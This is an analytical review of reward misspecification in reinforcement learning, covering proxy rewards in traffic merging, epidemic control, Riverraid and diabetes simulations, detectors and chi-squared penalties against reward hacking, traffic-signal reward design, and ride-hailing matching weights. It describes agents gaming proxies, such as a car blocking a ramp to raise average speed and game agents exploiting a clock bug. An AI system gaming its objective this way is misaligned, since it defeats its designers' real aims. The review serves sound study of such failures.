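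In the ride-hailing example, the best policy changed abruptly when the company changed a weight, whereas here the reward stayed the same and the learner improved. The smaller networks gave better service because they did not reach the highest proxy score, much as stalled training can hide a wrong weight. Tests on small networks alone would not have revealed the problem with the reward, and extending their trend to larger networks would not have predicted the drop in service.

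The paper's explanation is that more capable agents search a larger set of policies. That seems incomplete for the merge, because a small network could probably also represent a rule as simple as braking to a halt. Training may be less likely to reach that rule with a small network, for example because a car that only hesitates before merging holds up traffic without gaining anything. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

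The researchers also varied capability in ways other than network size. In the traffic environment, they rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In a simulated epidemic, more testing gave the policy better information about infections. The true reward tended to fall slightly, while the proxy showed no clear trend.

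### The nine proxies

Pan and colleagues also tested four environments besides the merge. One is a second road network with a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then one. Another is an epidemic simulation, based on data from Austin, Texas, in which the policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing rules each day. The other two are the Atari game Riverraid, where the policy flies a plane over a river, and a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes who needs insulin. The table gives their verdict on each proxy as the policy networks grew.

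| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Speed instead of commute time | Wrong quantity | Yes | Yes |
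| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Wrong quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Wrong quantity | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Wrong quantity | Yes | No |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Narrow scope | Yes | Yes |

The true reward fell in one of the four cases with wrong weights, three of the four that rewarded the wrong quantity, and the only one where the reward's scope was too narrow. In four of these five cases, the drop was sudden.

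In the epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but imposing strict rules when the public saw few signs of infection could cause unrest. For the diabetes patient, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. At about $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than it saved.

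The diabetes case also shows that the same objective can be the true aim or the proxy, depending on whose aims count. Pan and colleagues take the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, so health risk is the faulty proxy. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same simulator with the roles reversed, treating health as the true aim and cost as the proxy, and also finds reward hacking.

### How far to trust the table

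Misweighting can do more harm than the table suggests, because the table's verdicts cover only what happened as networks grew. In the same paper, Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training with the misweighted Riverraid reward. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but further training raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward.

The merge raises a similar doubt. To test detection methods, the researchers collected ten policies trained on a misweighted merge reward and labelled seven of them problematic. This is presumably the reward with too little weight on acceleration, since a penalty on lane changes fits the bottleneck better. The table records no fall for that reward, but the two results can both be right. One researcher assigned the labels by comparing the policies' true rewards with each other, and the collection leaves out ambiguous cases, so seven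 problematic policies out of ten need not mean that larger networks did worse. Still, the "no" in the table clearly doesn't mean that the reward was safe to train on.

Even the Riverraid shooting penalty, which the table also lists as unproblematic, led some agents to exploit a bug. They stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting while the game clock kept running.

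The comparison also depends on how the missing political cost is classified. If it counts as a weight of zero, the true reward fell in two of five misweightings and two of three wrong quantities, and the difference between the two kinds shrinks by nearly half. Even the original difference was weak evidence, because if the kind of fault made no difference, four failures among eight proxies would still split at least as unevenly as three to one about half the time.

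Nine hand-built proxies can show that each kind of fault can cause harm, and that the harm can appear suddenly. They can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the faults and their sizes. They also don't show that a wrong quantity is generally worse than a wrong weight, because "misweighting" covers both small and large errors.

### A proxy can be well correlated and still fail

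Pan and colleagues tested whether reward hacking occurs only when the proxy has little to do with the true reward. They computed the correlation between the two over 30 simulated runs, once for a policy from the first 1% of training and once for the policy with the highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, even where reward hacking occurred. It was lower for the trained policy than for the early one, but still high. Of the four environments tested, only the merge that rewarded speed instead of commute time had a negative correlation.

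*Correlated Proxies*, a later study, nevertheless finds a positive correlation between speed and commute-time rewards in the same merge. It uses a policy that imitates human drivers, and when people drive normally, faster traffic does mean shorter commutes. The relation does not hold when a car stands on the ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do. Average speed would therefore have passed a check on historical data, because the data would contain almost no examples of this behaviour.

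### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

A city may not be able to measure the true reward often enough to notice a bad policy. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector could recognise one by comparing it with a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best.

Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would give in the same situation. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, two standard ways of comparing probability distributions. The score for the whole run is either the average difference or the largest difference minus the smallest.

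The table shows how often each detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Proxy | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, narrow scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
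| Merge, speed for commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector works in every case, and a city would have to choose one before knowing which fault it had. The two averages do about as well as guessing on the policies trained on speed, where a person can see the failure most easily. The range does better on those policies and much better in the epidemic case, but it does poorly when the fault is narrow scope.

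The samples are also tiny. With seven problematic and three acceptable policies, there are only 21 pairs to compare, so the gap between 81.0% and 76.2% is a single pair. The paper also reports the F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. All three detectors have a best F-1 score of 0.824 on the misweighted merge. A detector that flagged every policy would score the same, because seven of the ten are problematic.

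Using a detector during training to steer the policy away from bad behaviour would also reward the policy for anything that fools the detector. Pan and colleagues therefore argue that detectors would need to stay reliable even when a policy is trained against them.

### Staying close to a policy that works

*Correlated Proxies* also starts from an acceptable policy, called the base policy, but uses it to limit training. The paper defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

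This definition is less strict than the one behind the hackability theorems, under which nearly every wrong weight counts as hackable. Suppose the ride-hailing company's wrong weight leads it to policy A, which has a true cost of 4.5. If the company ran C before, at a cost of 6, its service has improved and no hacking has occurred, although B, at a cost of 4, would have been better still. If it ran B before, the switch to A counts as hacking because service got worse.

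The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when the new policy spends its time differently from the base policy. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which adds up the following quantity over all combinations of state and action:

(new share − base share)² / base share

Here a share is how often a policy visits that combination, with later steps counting for less. Dividing by the base share makes the divergence grow quickly when the new policy often visits situations that are rare under the base policy. Raising a share from 50% to 59% adds about 0.016 to the divergence, while raising one from 1% to 10% adds 0.81, fifty times as much. The divergence is infinite if the new policy visits a situation that the base policy never visits. A car that parks on the ramp spends nearly all its time in situations that are very rare in human driving.

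The penalty comes from a bound on the true reward. Write χ² for the divergence, and measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

To see why, we can rescale both rewards to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder, which has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy. A new policy can raise the average remainder only by changing how often it visits each situation, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that rise to √(1 − r²) × √χ². Any gain in the proxy beyond this limit must come from the true reward.

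For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the divergence is 0.25. The remainder can then account for at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the proxy has risen by 0.4, the true reward has risen by at least 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. If the proxy has risen by only 0.2, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.125.

The base policy has no gain and no divergence, so it scores zero on the right-hand side. If training finds the policy with the highest penalised score, that score is at least zero, and the policy's true reward can't be lower than the base policy's. The guarantee requires that r, the assumed correlation, isn't too high. Setting r too low only makes the penalty larger than necessary.

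The bound can guarantee against loss, but it does not guarantee improvement. For any correlation between 0 and 1, *Correlated Proxies* constructs a problem in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but the bound is not positive for any policy.

### Results in the merge

The base policy for the merge learned to imitate cars following the Intelligent Driver Model. Training started from this policy, and the researchers chose settings under which reward hacking would occur if there were no penalty. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs, in thousands, at the best penalty strength for that method.

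| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on speed, chi-squared penalty on actions only | −1.29 |
| Trained on speed, chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, training produced a result about 25 times as bad as imitating human drivers. With a penalty on visited states and actions, training closed 84% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, even though it still optimised average speed.

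Penalising changes in the choice of action, without regard to the states they lead to, did almost as well in the merge. But it can't guarantee an improvement in general, because small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. In the diabetes simulation, a policy gave slightly less insulin each time than the base policy did. Each action was close to the base policy's, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

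The −1.15 figure is optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength. A designer without the true reward can't do that, and the detailed results show what they could expect instead.

| Penalty strength | Median true reward (thousands) | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 | 0.06 |
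| 0.0001 | −1.38 | 0.29 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 | 0.29 |

Halving the best strength still gave a good median, but the large spread means that at least one run went badly wrong. Halving it again brought the hacking back. Too strong a penalty did much less harm than too weak a one. The theory sets the strength at √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. That standard deviation is 0.0002 here, so the strength cannot exceed 0.0002. A designer who knew nothing about the correlation r could use that maximum and get −1.85, which is better than the base policy.

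### What the remedy needs and costs

The method needs an acceptable base policy. If that policy is poor, the method guarantees only that the result will be no worse. A dispatch company could use the rule it already runs, but a service with no history would have to build a base policy first.

It also makes training more complicated. Nobody can compute the divergence directly in a large simulation, so a second neural network, called a discriminator, learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and its output estimates the ratio between their visit shares. Each training round needs fresh runs from both policies. The researchers also had to cap the penalty and discard extreme values to keep training stable.

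Less obviously, the penalty discourages good ways of merging along with bad ones. If some way of merging would shorten everyone's commute but human drivers never use it, the penalty applies to it just as it does to stopping on the ramp.

### Later work on the same environments

Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with this penalty still visited some situations that the base policy never does. They attribute this to the discriminator receiving too few updates to estimate the ratios well. More discriminator training sharply reduced these visits.

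They also replaced the bound with an exact worst case. Their method considers every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. With gains measured as before, the worst possible true gain is

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.4, this comes to 0.14, slightly better than the 0.125 that the original bound guarantees.

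Liu and colleagues report higher worst-case rewards than the earlier method in the traffic, epidemic, diabetes and language-model environments, with competitive true rewards. The higher worst-case rewards are partly to be expected, because they trained their policies on the quantity they then measured. Their evaluation also leaves out runs that enter situations the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, and separately reports how often those situations occur. They chose r without looking at the true reward, by picking the value with the best worst-case result (0.3 for traffic), but they acknowledge that no principled way to choose it exists yet.

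A second version of their method deals with uncertain weights more directly. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities and looks for the worst weights consistent with the correlation. A designer can see from these weights which objectives the policy is neglecting. This version did worse when the evaluation used quantities missing from the proxy, so it is better suited to misweighting than to the merge, where the proxy omits commute time.

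Another approach, from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), adds a learned correction to the designer's proxy reward. The method trains a policy on the current reward, pairs its runs with runs from a reference policy, and collects judgments of which run in each pair is better. It then adjusts the correction to fit those judgments and repeats the process. In the merge, a person would presumably prefer a run in which the car joins the highway to one in which it blocks the ramp.

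Either raising the reward for merging or lowering it for stopping would fit such an answer. The method is biased toward lowering the reward of the rejected run, on the assumption that most faulty rewards are too high for some bad behaviour. It is also biased toward leaving the reward unchanged on pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. Both biases weaken over successive rounds, in case the assumptions behind them are wrong.

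The correction can depend on any step from one state to the next, so it can repair a wrong quantity as well as a wrong weight. The reference policy doesn't have to perform well because it only provides a contrast. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that on the benchmarks from the nine-proxy study, their method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, a formula based on the true reward generated the answers in these experiments, whereas real people would have to watch the runs and notice the car waiting on the ramp.

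## Traffic signals: replacing a weighted sum with one measured quantity

At the merge, rewarding average speed failed because a higher average speed doesn't always mean a shorter commute. For traffic lights, a short proof links the number of stopped cars to average travel time, so the reward needs no guessed weights. But real junctions violate several of the proof's conditions.

A signal controller chooses the phase, meaning the set of movements that have a green light at the same time. Each change of phase wastes time, because yellow and all-red periods lasting three to six seconds separate one green from the next (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods*, 2019). The controller therefore has to balance the wait of drivers at red against the time lost by switching. The usual goal is a short average travel time, but the controller can't observe travel time when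 it makes a decision or trace it to any single decision, as *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025) explains. Designers therefore reward quantities that sensors can measure immediately.

### Six terms and their coefficients

*Integrating Independent and Centralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Network Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Zha, 2019) uses a typical reward, computed every five seconds.

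| Term | Measure | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Halted vehicles on the incoming lanes | −0.5 |
| Waiting | Average minutes halted, for each lane | −0.5 |
| Delay | 1 − average speed / speed limit, for each lane | −0.5 |
| Emergency stops | Vehicles that slow by more than 4.5 m/s within a second | −0.25 |
| Phase changes | Number of changes | −1 |
| Throughput | Vehicles that pass the light | +1 |

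The paper bases its reward on two earlier systems and gives no reason for the coefficients. A minute of average waiting on a lane counts the same as one halted vehicle. Queue, waiting and delay all rise when a car stops, so the reward counts the same stop three times. The queue term also adds up the queue at every time step within the five seconds, so recording the traffic twice as often would double its weight relative to a phase change, even with the same coefficients.

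Weighted rewards are still in use. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) weights waiting at −0.7, speed at 0.2 and fuel at −0.1, after dividing each by a typical maximum. The paper's text gives those maximums as 15 m/s for speed and 50 mL for fuel, but its formula uses 20 and 100, which cuts the effective weight on speed by a quarter and on fuel by half.

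Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, report that small changes in the weights on queue length and waiting time led to very different travel times. They support this with one plot, which is weak evidence of how often it happens. The earlier loss bound doesn't rule out such large differences, because travel time isn't a term in the weighted sum. Unstable training could also produce this pattern.

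### Counting the cars that wait

Zheng and colleagues drop the weights and reward only minus the number of queued vehicles. To see why this should work, take N vehicles, the first arriving at time 0 and the last leaving at time τ. For every second, give each vehicle a 1 if it is waiting and a 0 if it isn't. Adding the ones second by second gives the queue length at each moment, so the grand total is τ times the average queue. Adding the same ones vehicle by vehicle gives each vehicle's wait, so the grand total is also N times the average wait. A vehicle that never waits covers the approach, of length l, at its free speed μ. Therefore

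average travel time = τ × (average queue) / N + l/μ

Suppose four cars drive up a 100-metre approach at 10 m/s, so each needs at least 10 seconds. The light stays red until second 20, and the cars wait 10, 8, 6 and 0 seconds. The last car leaves at second 30. The waits total 24 seconds, so the average queue over those 30 seconds is 24/30, or 0.8 cars. The formula gives 30 × 0.8 / 4 + 10 = 16 seconds, which matches the average of the four trips (20, 18, 16 and 10 seconds). If an earlier green cuts the waits to 4, 2, 0 and 0 seconds, the average queue falls to 0.2 cars and the average trip to 11.5 seconds.

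The relation is a form of Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, and it also holds in other researchers' data. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Alsaqabi (2026) simulated a day at a junction in Kuwait. The trained controller served 36,228 vehicles with an average queue of 11.41. Multiplying the queue by the 86,400 seconds in a day and dividing by the number of vehicles gives an average wait of 27.2 seconds, and the study reports 27.22.

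### One term against several

Zheng and colleagues compared rewards on the same learner, with steady artificial traffic. They chose the weights in the mixed rewards by cross-validation.

| Reward | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| Queue | 31.7 s |
| All vehicles on the approach | 33.2 s |
| All vehicles and queue | 33.5 s |
| Waiting and queue | 34.9 s |
| Waiting | 37.3 s |
| Delay and queue | 40.0 s |
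| Delay | 105.6 s |

No mixture beat the queue alone. Counting all vehicles on the approach, moving or not, did 1.5 seconds worse than the queue, which is a little surprising. That count adds up to total travel time exactly, so in theory it should do at least as well. The gap probably reflects training more than the objective.

On recorded traffic from two Chinese cities and Los Angeles, the queue reward beat IntelliLight, one of the systems behind the six-term reward, at all twelve junctions, with travel times 12% to 53% lower. But IntelliLight also takes in more information about the traffic, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the reward.

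Alsaqabi's results look less favourable to a single term. The full reward puts 0.3 each on throughput, queue and waiting, with waiting first divided by ten. Removing terms and retraining gave these delays:

| Reward or controller | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Throughput, queue and waiting | 27.8 s |
| Throughput and queue | 30.7 s |
| Throughput and waiting | 32.7 s |
| Throughput only | 76.6 s |
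| Fixed timing | 49.1 s |
| Green time set by queue length | 41.9 s |

Dropping the waiting term raised the delay by 10%, although according to the derivation the queue already measures everything that matters for delay. The five random seeds seem to vary only the test traffic, not the training, so a 10% gap could come from one lucky or unlucky training run. The study also didn't test the queue without throughput. The much larger finding is that the controller needs one of the two congestion terms but not both, as one would expect if they measure nearly the same thing.

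Throughput alone is a weak training signal because nearly every car eventually gets through, whether the control is good or bad. In the main comparison, fixed timing served 36,223 vehicles with a delay of 50.7 seconds, and the trained controller served 36,228 with a delay of 27.2 seconds.

### Where the proof stops holding

The derivation follows a fixed set of vehicles until all of them have left. If some never get through, average travel time can improve while service gets worse. Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, trained one controller to reduce waiting time and another to reduce the change in waiting time from one step to the next. The waiting-time controller had a shorter average trip (22.6 seconds against 47.8), but it served fewer vehicles (381 against 656) and had a longer average queue (80 against 14). Its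 average trip was probably shorter because the average leaves out vehicles that stayed stuck at red.

Cross-evaluation suggests that the problem here was the training, not the choice of waiting time as the objective. The controller trained on waiting time left vehicles waiting 320 seconds on average, while the one trained on changes left them waiting 4.4 seconds.

The proof also gives all waiting equal weight, whenever it happens, but most algorithms discount the future. Suppose that keeping the current phase gives queues of 4, 4, 4 and 4 at the next four decisions, and switching gives 6, 6, 2 and 1. Switching has the lower total, 15 against 16. With a discount factor of 0.8 per decision, however, switching totals 12.6 and keeping the phase totals 11.8, so the controller keeps the phase. Discounting biases the controller against switching because the longer queues come first and count more.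 But Zheng and colleagues found that their controller did much worse when it ignored the future altogether.

A junction can shorten its own queue by lengthening a neighbour's. Zhang and colleagues describe a junction with little north–south traffic that gives east–west drivers an almost constant green light, which overloads a neighbouring junction that has heavy north–south traffic. Summing the queues at all junctions would extend the derivation to the whole network, as long as every waiting car is counted somewhere. Zhang and colleagues instead weight each junction's reward by how central it is in the road network, using PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. Controllers that each minimise only their own queue can still do well. In three simulated networks, those of Zheng and colleagues had the shortest travel times of all the methods tested, beating the best alternative by 5% to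 66%.

Long queues cause a different problem when they spill back. If the sensors on an approach can detect at most 40 cars, the controller receives the same penalty for a queue of 60 as for a queue of 40. The cars at the back may also block another junction, so the sixtieth car can do more harm than the tenth. *Large-scale Regional Traffic Signal Control Based on Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore ignores short queues, penalizes moderate ones by one point per car, and multiplies the penalty by a large factor once a queue passes a threshold for heavy congestion. This factor is a weight whose value the derivation does not determine.

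### Average speed at a Manchester junction

Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, compared rewards in a simulation of a real four-arm junction in Greater Manchester. They calibrated the simulation with three and a half months of sensor data and kept the safety rules of the real signals. The controller could give a green light to the main road or the side roads, and extend it by 0.6 seconds at a time. For each reward, they trained ten controllers, tested each on 100 traffic scenarios at each of three levels of demand, and kept the best one. The table gives average waiting times for some of the rewards and for two conventional controllers.

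| Reward or controller | 1,714 vehicles/h | 2,117 vehicles/h | 2,400 vehicles/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed × demand | 6.1 s | 8.2 s | 14.3 s |
| Average speed | 6.2 s | 8.6 s | 15.0 s |
| Queue | 6.6 s | 9.0 s | 16.2 s |
| Stopped time | 6.6 s | 11.9 s | 26.3 s |
| Throughput | 28.0 s | 51.2 s | 55.7 s |
| Longest queue first | 6.3 s | 9.5 s | 21.3 s |
| Vehicle-actuated control | 8.7 s | 14.8 s | 27.9 s |

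The speed reward came first at every level once the researchers multiplied it by an estimate of demand. It beat the queue reward only slightly, and choosing the best of ten runs hides how often training on each reward fails.

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that a reward based on speed performs best in heavy traffic because it also penalises slow-moving cars, which a count of stopped cars misses. The derivation also misses them, since it treats a crawling car as one that isn't delayed.

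Stopped time did much worse as a reward, although the researchers used it to judge every controller. They point out that it includes information from earlier moments, while speeds and queues are snapshots, which suit the learning algorithm better. Heavy discounting may also have contributed. The discount factor was 0.8 per decision, so during a run of 0.6-second extensions, a penalty six seconds away counted for only about a tenth of its full value.

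Rewarding average speed led a car to park on the ramp in the merge, and it could lead a traffic light to hold a side road at red for the same reason. If 20 cars pass at the speed limit on the main road while one waits on the side road, the average is still 95% of the limit. But the side roads in Manchester carry considerable traffic, so a permanent red keeps adding stationary cars to the average. With 20 cars waiting, the average falls to 50%, and the controller can gain much more reward by switching. This protection would be weak for a side road with one car every ten minutes, or where the queue soon extends past the sensors.

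Mundane and colleagues' results give some cause for caution. With all vehicles weighted equally, their momentum reward is average speed. Signals trained on it served the most vehicles and had the lowest emissions, but vehicles waited 16.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.4 seconds under the reward for changes in waiting time. The average wait under the momentum reward also varied widely between the three training runs.

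Cabrejas Egea and colleagues state that the Manchester research has since been deployed to manage real traffic, but their paper gives no measurements from the street. Alsaqabi's study is a simulation and lists calibration and validation in the field as future work.

### When some road users count for more

The queue reward counts every second of waiting equally, no matter which car is waiting or how long it has already waited. One car that waits 40 seconds adds the same penalty as four cars that wait 10 seconds each. If the reward instead penalizes each car every second by its accumulated wait, the single car's penalty is 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820, while the four cars' combined penalty is 220. A designer who replaces such a term with the queue loses its protection against very long waits.

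A reward that counts vehicles gives a bus the same weight as a car and leaves out pedestrians. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) reviewed 44 studies and found only two whose rewards also included other modes of transport, such as walking. It also describes a 2025 method that counts the travellers affected by delay, whether in cars, on public transport or on foot. This fits the derivation well, because counting waiting people instead of waiting vehicles gives the average travel time per person and weights each bus by its number of passengers.

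*Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020) added pedestrians to the Manchester junction, which required combining a reward for vehicles with one for pedestrians. Rewards based on waiting time, delay or throughput needed hand-tuned weights, with 80% or 95% on pedestrians in some versions. Speed and queue rewards worked with equal weights, and speed again gave the lowest waiting times for both groups. But with equal weights in the queue reward, one waiting pedestrian counts the same as one waiting vehicle, however many people are inside it.

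Weights also return when the aim is to cut emissions. Agand, Iskrov and Chen (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Intelligent Traffic Signal Controls with Optimized CO2 emissions*, searched for the vehicle weights that gave the least CO2 and settled on 3 for a heavy truck, 2 for a bus and 1.05 for a light-duty vehicle. Mundane and colleagues weight by mass instead, so a truck counts as about 5.3 cars and a bus as 8. Both sets of weights are meant to lower emissions, but they rank buses and trucks in opposite order.

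Agand and colleagues also tested how much the exact weights matter by varying the truck's weight between 2.8 and 4.4 and the others in proportion. They rank pressure (the difference between the numbers of vehicles on incoming and outgoing lanes) as the most robust reward, followed by waiting time and then the squared queue. The experiment covers only pressure and waiting time, and the squared queue's rank comes from a formula for how much the reward changes when a weight changes.

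That formula isn't conclusive. With ten cars coming in and nine going out, raising one incoming car's weight by 10% increases the pressure by 10%, but the square of a ten-car queue by only 2%. More importantly, a reward's value can change without changing which policy is best.

In traffic made up only of ordinary cars, the weighted and unweighted rewards should give the same emissions, so differences between them indicate noise. For one algorithm trained on the squared queue, the CO2 figure rose from 55.9 to 88.7, but for the algorithm that did best on waiting time, it changed by only 2%. With that second algorithm, adding the weights in the heaviest mix of trucks and buses cut CO2 by 17% and travel time by 12%, which is probably a real effect. Many of the smaller differences in the study could be due to random variation in training.

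## Ride-hailing: how long to wait before matching riders and drivers

A ride-hailing passenger waits first for the app to find a driver and then for the driver to arrive. The app may find a closer driver if it holds the request for a while, so shortening the first wait can lengthen the second.

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes Lyft's dispatcher and gives a small example. Rider 1 requests a car at 6 pm, when driver A is three minutes away and driver B is two minutes away. Rider 2 requests one at 6:01 and is ten minutes from A and five from B. If the app matches rider 1 at once, it sends B to rider 1 and A to rider 2, and the pickups take 12 minutes in total. If it waits until 6:01 to match rider 1, it can send A to rider 1 and B to rider 2, and the pickups take 8 minutes in total.

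Holding the request adds one minute of match wait and saves four minutes of pickup. With equal weights, holding is better. If a minute of match wait counts four times as much as a minute of pickup, the two plans tie. At any higher ratio, the app should match rider 1 at once.

No ratio between the weights on match wait and pickup wait is obviously correct. *Timing the Match* (2025) trains a policy to choose matching times that minimise passengers' total wait, which for an unshared ride weights the two equally. But a pickup also takes up the driver's time, which is a reason to give it more weight. *Optimizing Online Matching for Ride-Sourcing Services with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concentrates on pickup time, and decides at every interval whether each request should join the matching pool yet. However, a rider who hasn't been matched doesn't know when a driver will come,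 which is a reason to give the match wait more weight.

When drivers are scarce, holding requests can shorten both the wait for a match and the wait for the pickup. If the nearest free driver is far away, the pickup takes long, the driver serves fewer riders that day, and the next rider's nearest driver is likely to be even farther away. Azagirre and colleagues use the usual name for this spiral, the wild goose chase. It also occurs in the simulator used for *RAST-MoE-RL*, where a rule that matched every request as soon as possible kept running out of nearby drivers, so riders waited 212 seconds for a match and 825 for the pickup. The best learned policy held some requests and cut these waits to 182 and 523 seconds. Holding every request for a fixed 20 seconds gave 201 and 842, so the benefit depends on choosing when to hold.

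### Seven ratios in San Francisco

The study uses records of Uber and Lyft trips in San Francisco in 2019, when the city had about 170,000 completed trips a day. The policy divides the city into zones and repeatedly decides, for each zone, whether to match riders and drivers now or wait. Its network contains 16 sub-networks, called experts, and uses four of them at a time. Training uses PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and the tests use periods left out of the training data.

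The table gives average waits in seconds for policies trained under seven fixed ratios of match weight to pickup weight, and for one trained with an adaptive penalty on late requests. The study doesn't report the figures in the last two columns, which are weighted sums of its average waits.

| Ratio, match : pickup | Match wait | Pickup wait | Cost at this ratio | Adaptive policy's cost at this ratio |
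|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:8 | 2,236 | 456 | 5,884 | 4,373 |
| 1:4 | 1,387 | 501 | 3,391 | 2,277 |
| 1:1 | 283 | 508 | 791 | 705 |
| 2:1 | 291 | 511 | 1,093 | 886 |
| 3:1 | 278 | 532 | 1,366 | 1,067 |
| 4:1 | 257 | 536 | 1,564 | 1,248 |
| 8:1 | 0 | 1,746 | 1,746 | 1,972 |
| Adaptive | 181 | 524 | | |

The study calls the extreme waits reward hacking, but cross-evaluation suggests a different explanation for most of the table. The adaptive policy does better at six of the seven ratios than the policy trained on that ratio, with a 20% lower cost at 4:1. The policies trained at 3:1 and 4:1 are worse than the adaptive policy on both waits, so no choice of weights would make them preferable.

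Even without the adaptive policy, the comparison shows that the policy trained for a given ratio isn't always the best at that ratio. At 1:8, the policy trained with equal weights scores 4,347 and the one trained for 1:8 scores 5,884, where lower is better. So at most ratios, training either missed a better policy for the stated weights or found one that worked only on the training periods. The study reports that rewards rose during training at every ratio and that the policies trained with fixed ratios did less well on the test periods, which suggests poor generalisation. Average waits on the training periods would help to show which explanation is right.

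At 8:1 the weights seem to be at fault. Compared with the adaptive policy, the 8:1 policy saves 181 seconds of match wait and adds 1,222 seconds of pickup, or 6.75 seconds for each second saved. A designer who chooses 8:1 accepts that trade. However, the figures for this policy are odd. The reported standard deviation of the match wait is 38 seconds, which is hardly possible when the average is zero and no wait can be negative. It is also unclear how a policy that can only match or hold could have a shorter match wait than the 212 seconds of the rule that always matches at once.

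Multiplying average waits by fixed weights only approximates the reward that each policy was trained to maximise. In training, the weight on pickups varies with congestion, and the full design also penalises late requests.

A loophole might also explain the very long waits at 1:4 and 1:8. The reward penalizes pickup time only when a pickup happens, so a request that is still open when the simulation ends may never incur that penalty. At 1:8, a 456-second pickup carries the same penalty as holding a request for 3,648 seconds, or about an hour, so holding a request until the end could incur a smaller penalty than serving it. Whether this happened depends on how the simulator treats open requests. If it did, these policies did well on their own reward by exploiting a real flaw, and the conclusion drawn from the arithmetic above, that training was at fault, is wrong.

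### Stating a limit instead of a weight

The adaptive reward keeps the two weighted waits and subtracts a further penalty:

λ × (share of late requests − 5%)

A request is late if its match or pickup takes longer than a set threshold, and the designer accepts at most 5% of late requests. The multiplier λ is a weight that the algorithm sets for itself. After each step it changes to

λ + ξ × (share of late requests − 5%)

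or to zero if that number is negative. The step size ξ controls how fast it moves.

Suppose λ is 1, ξ is 2, and the limit on late requests is 5%. If 15% of requests are late, λ rises by 2 × 0.10 to 1.2, which increases the penalty for lateness. If only 1% are late, λ falls by 0.08. λ settles when the policy keeps late requests at about 5%. In the San Francisco experiments, λ started near zero, climbed while the policy often exceeded the limit, and then stayed within a narrow band.

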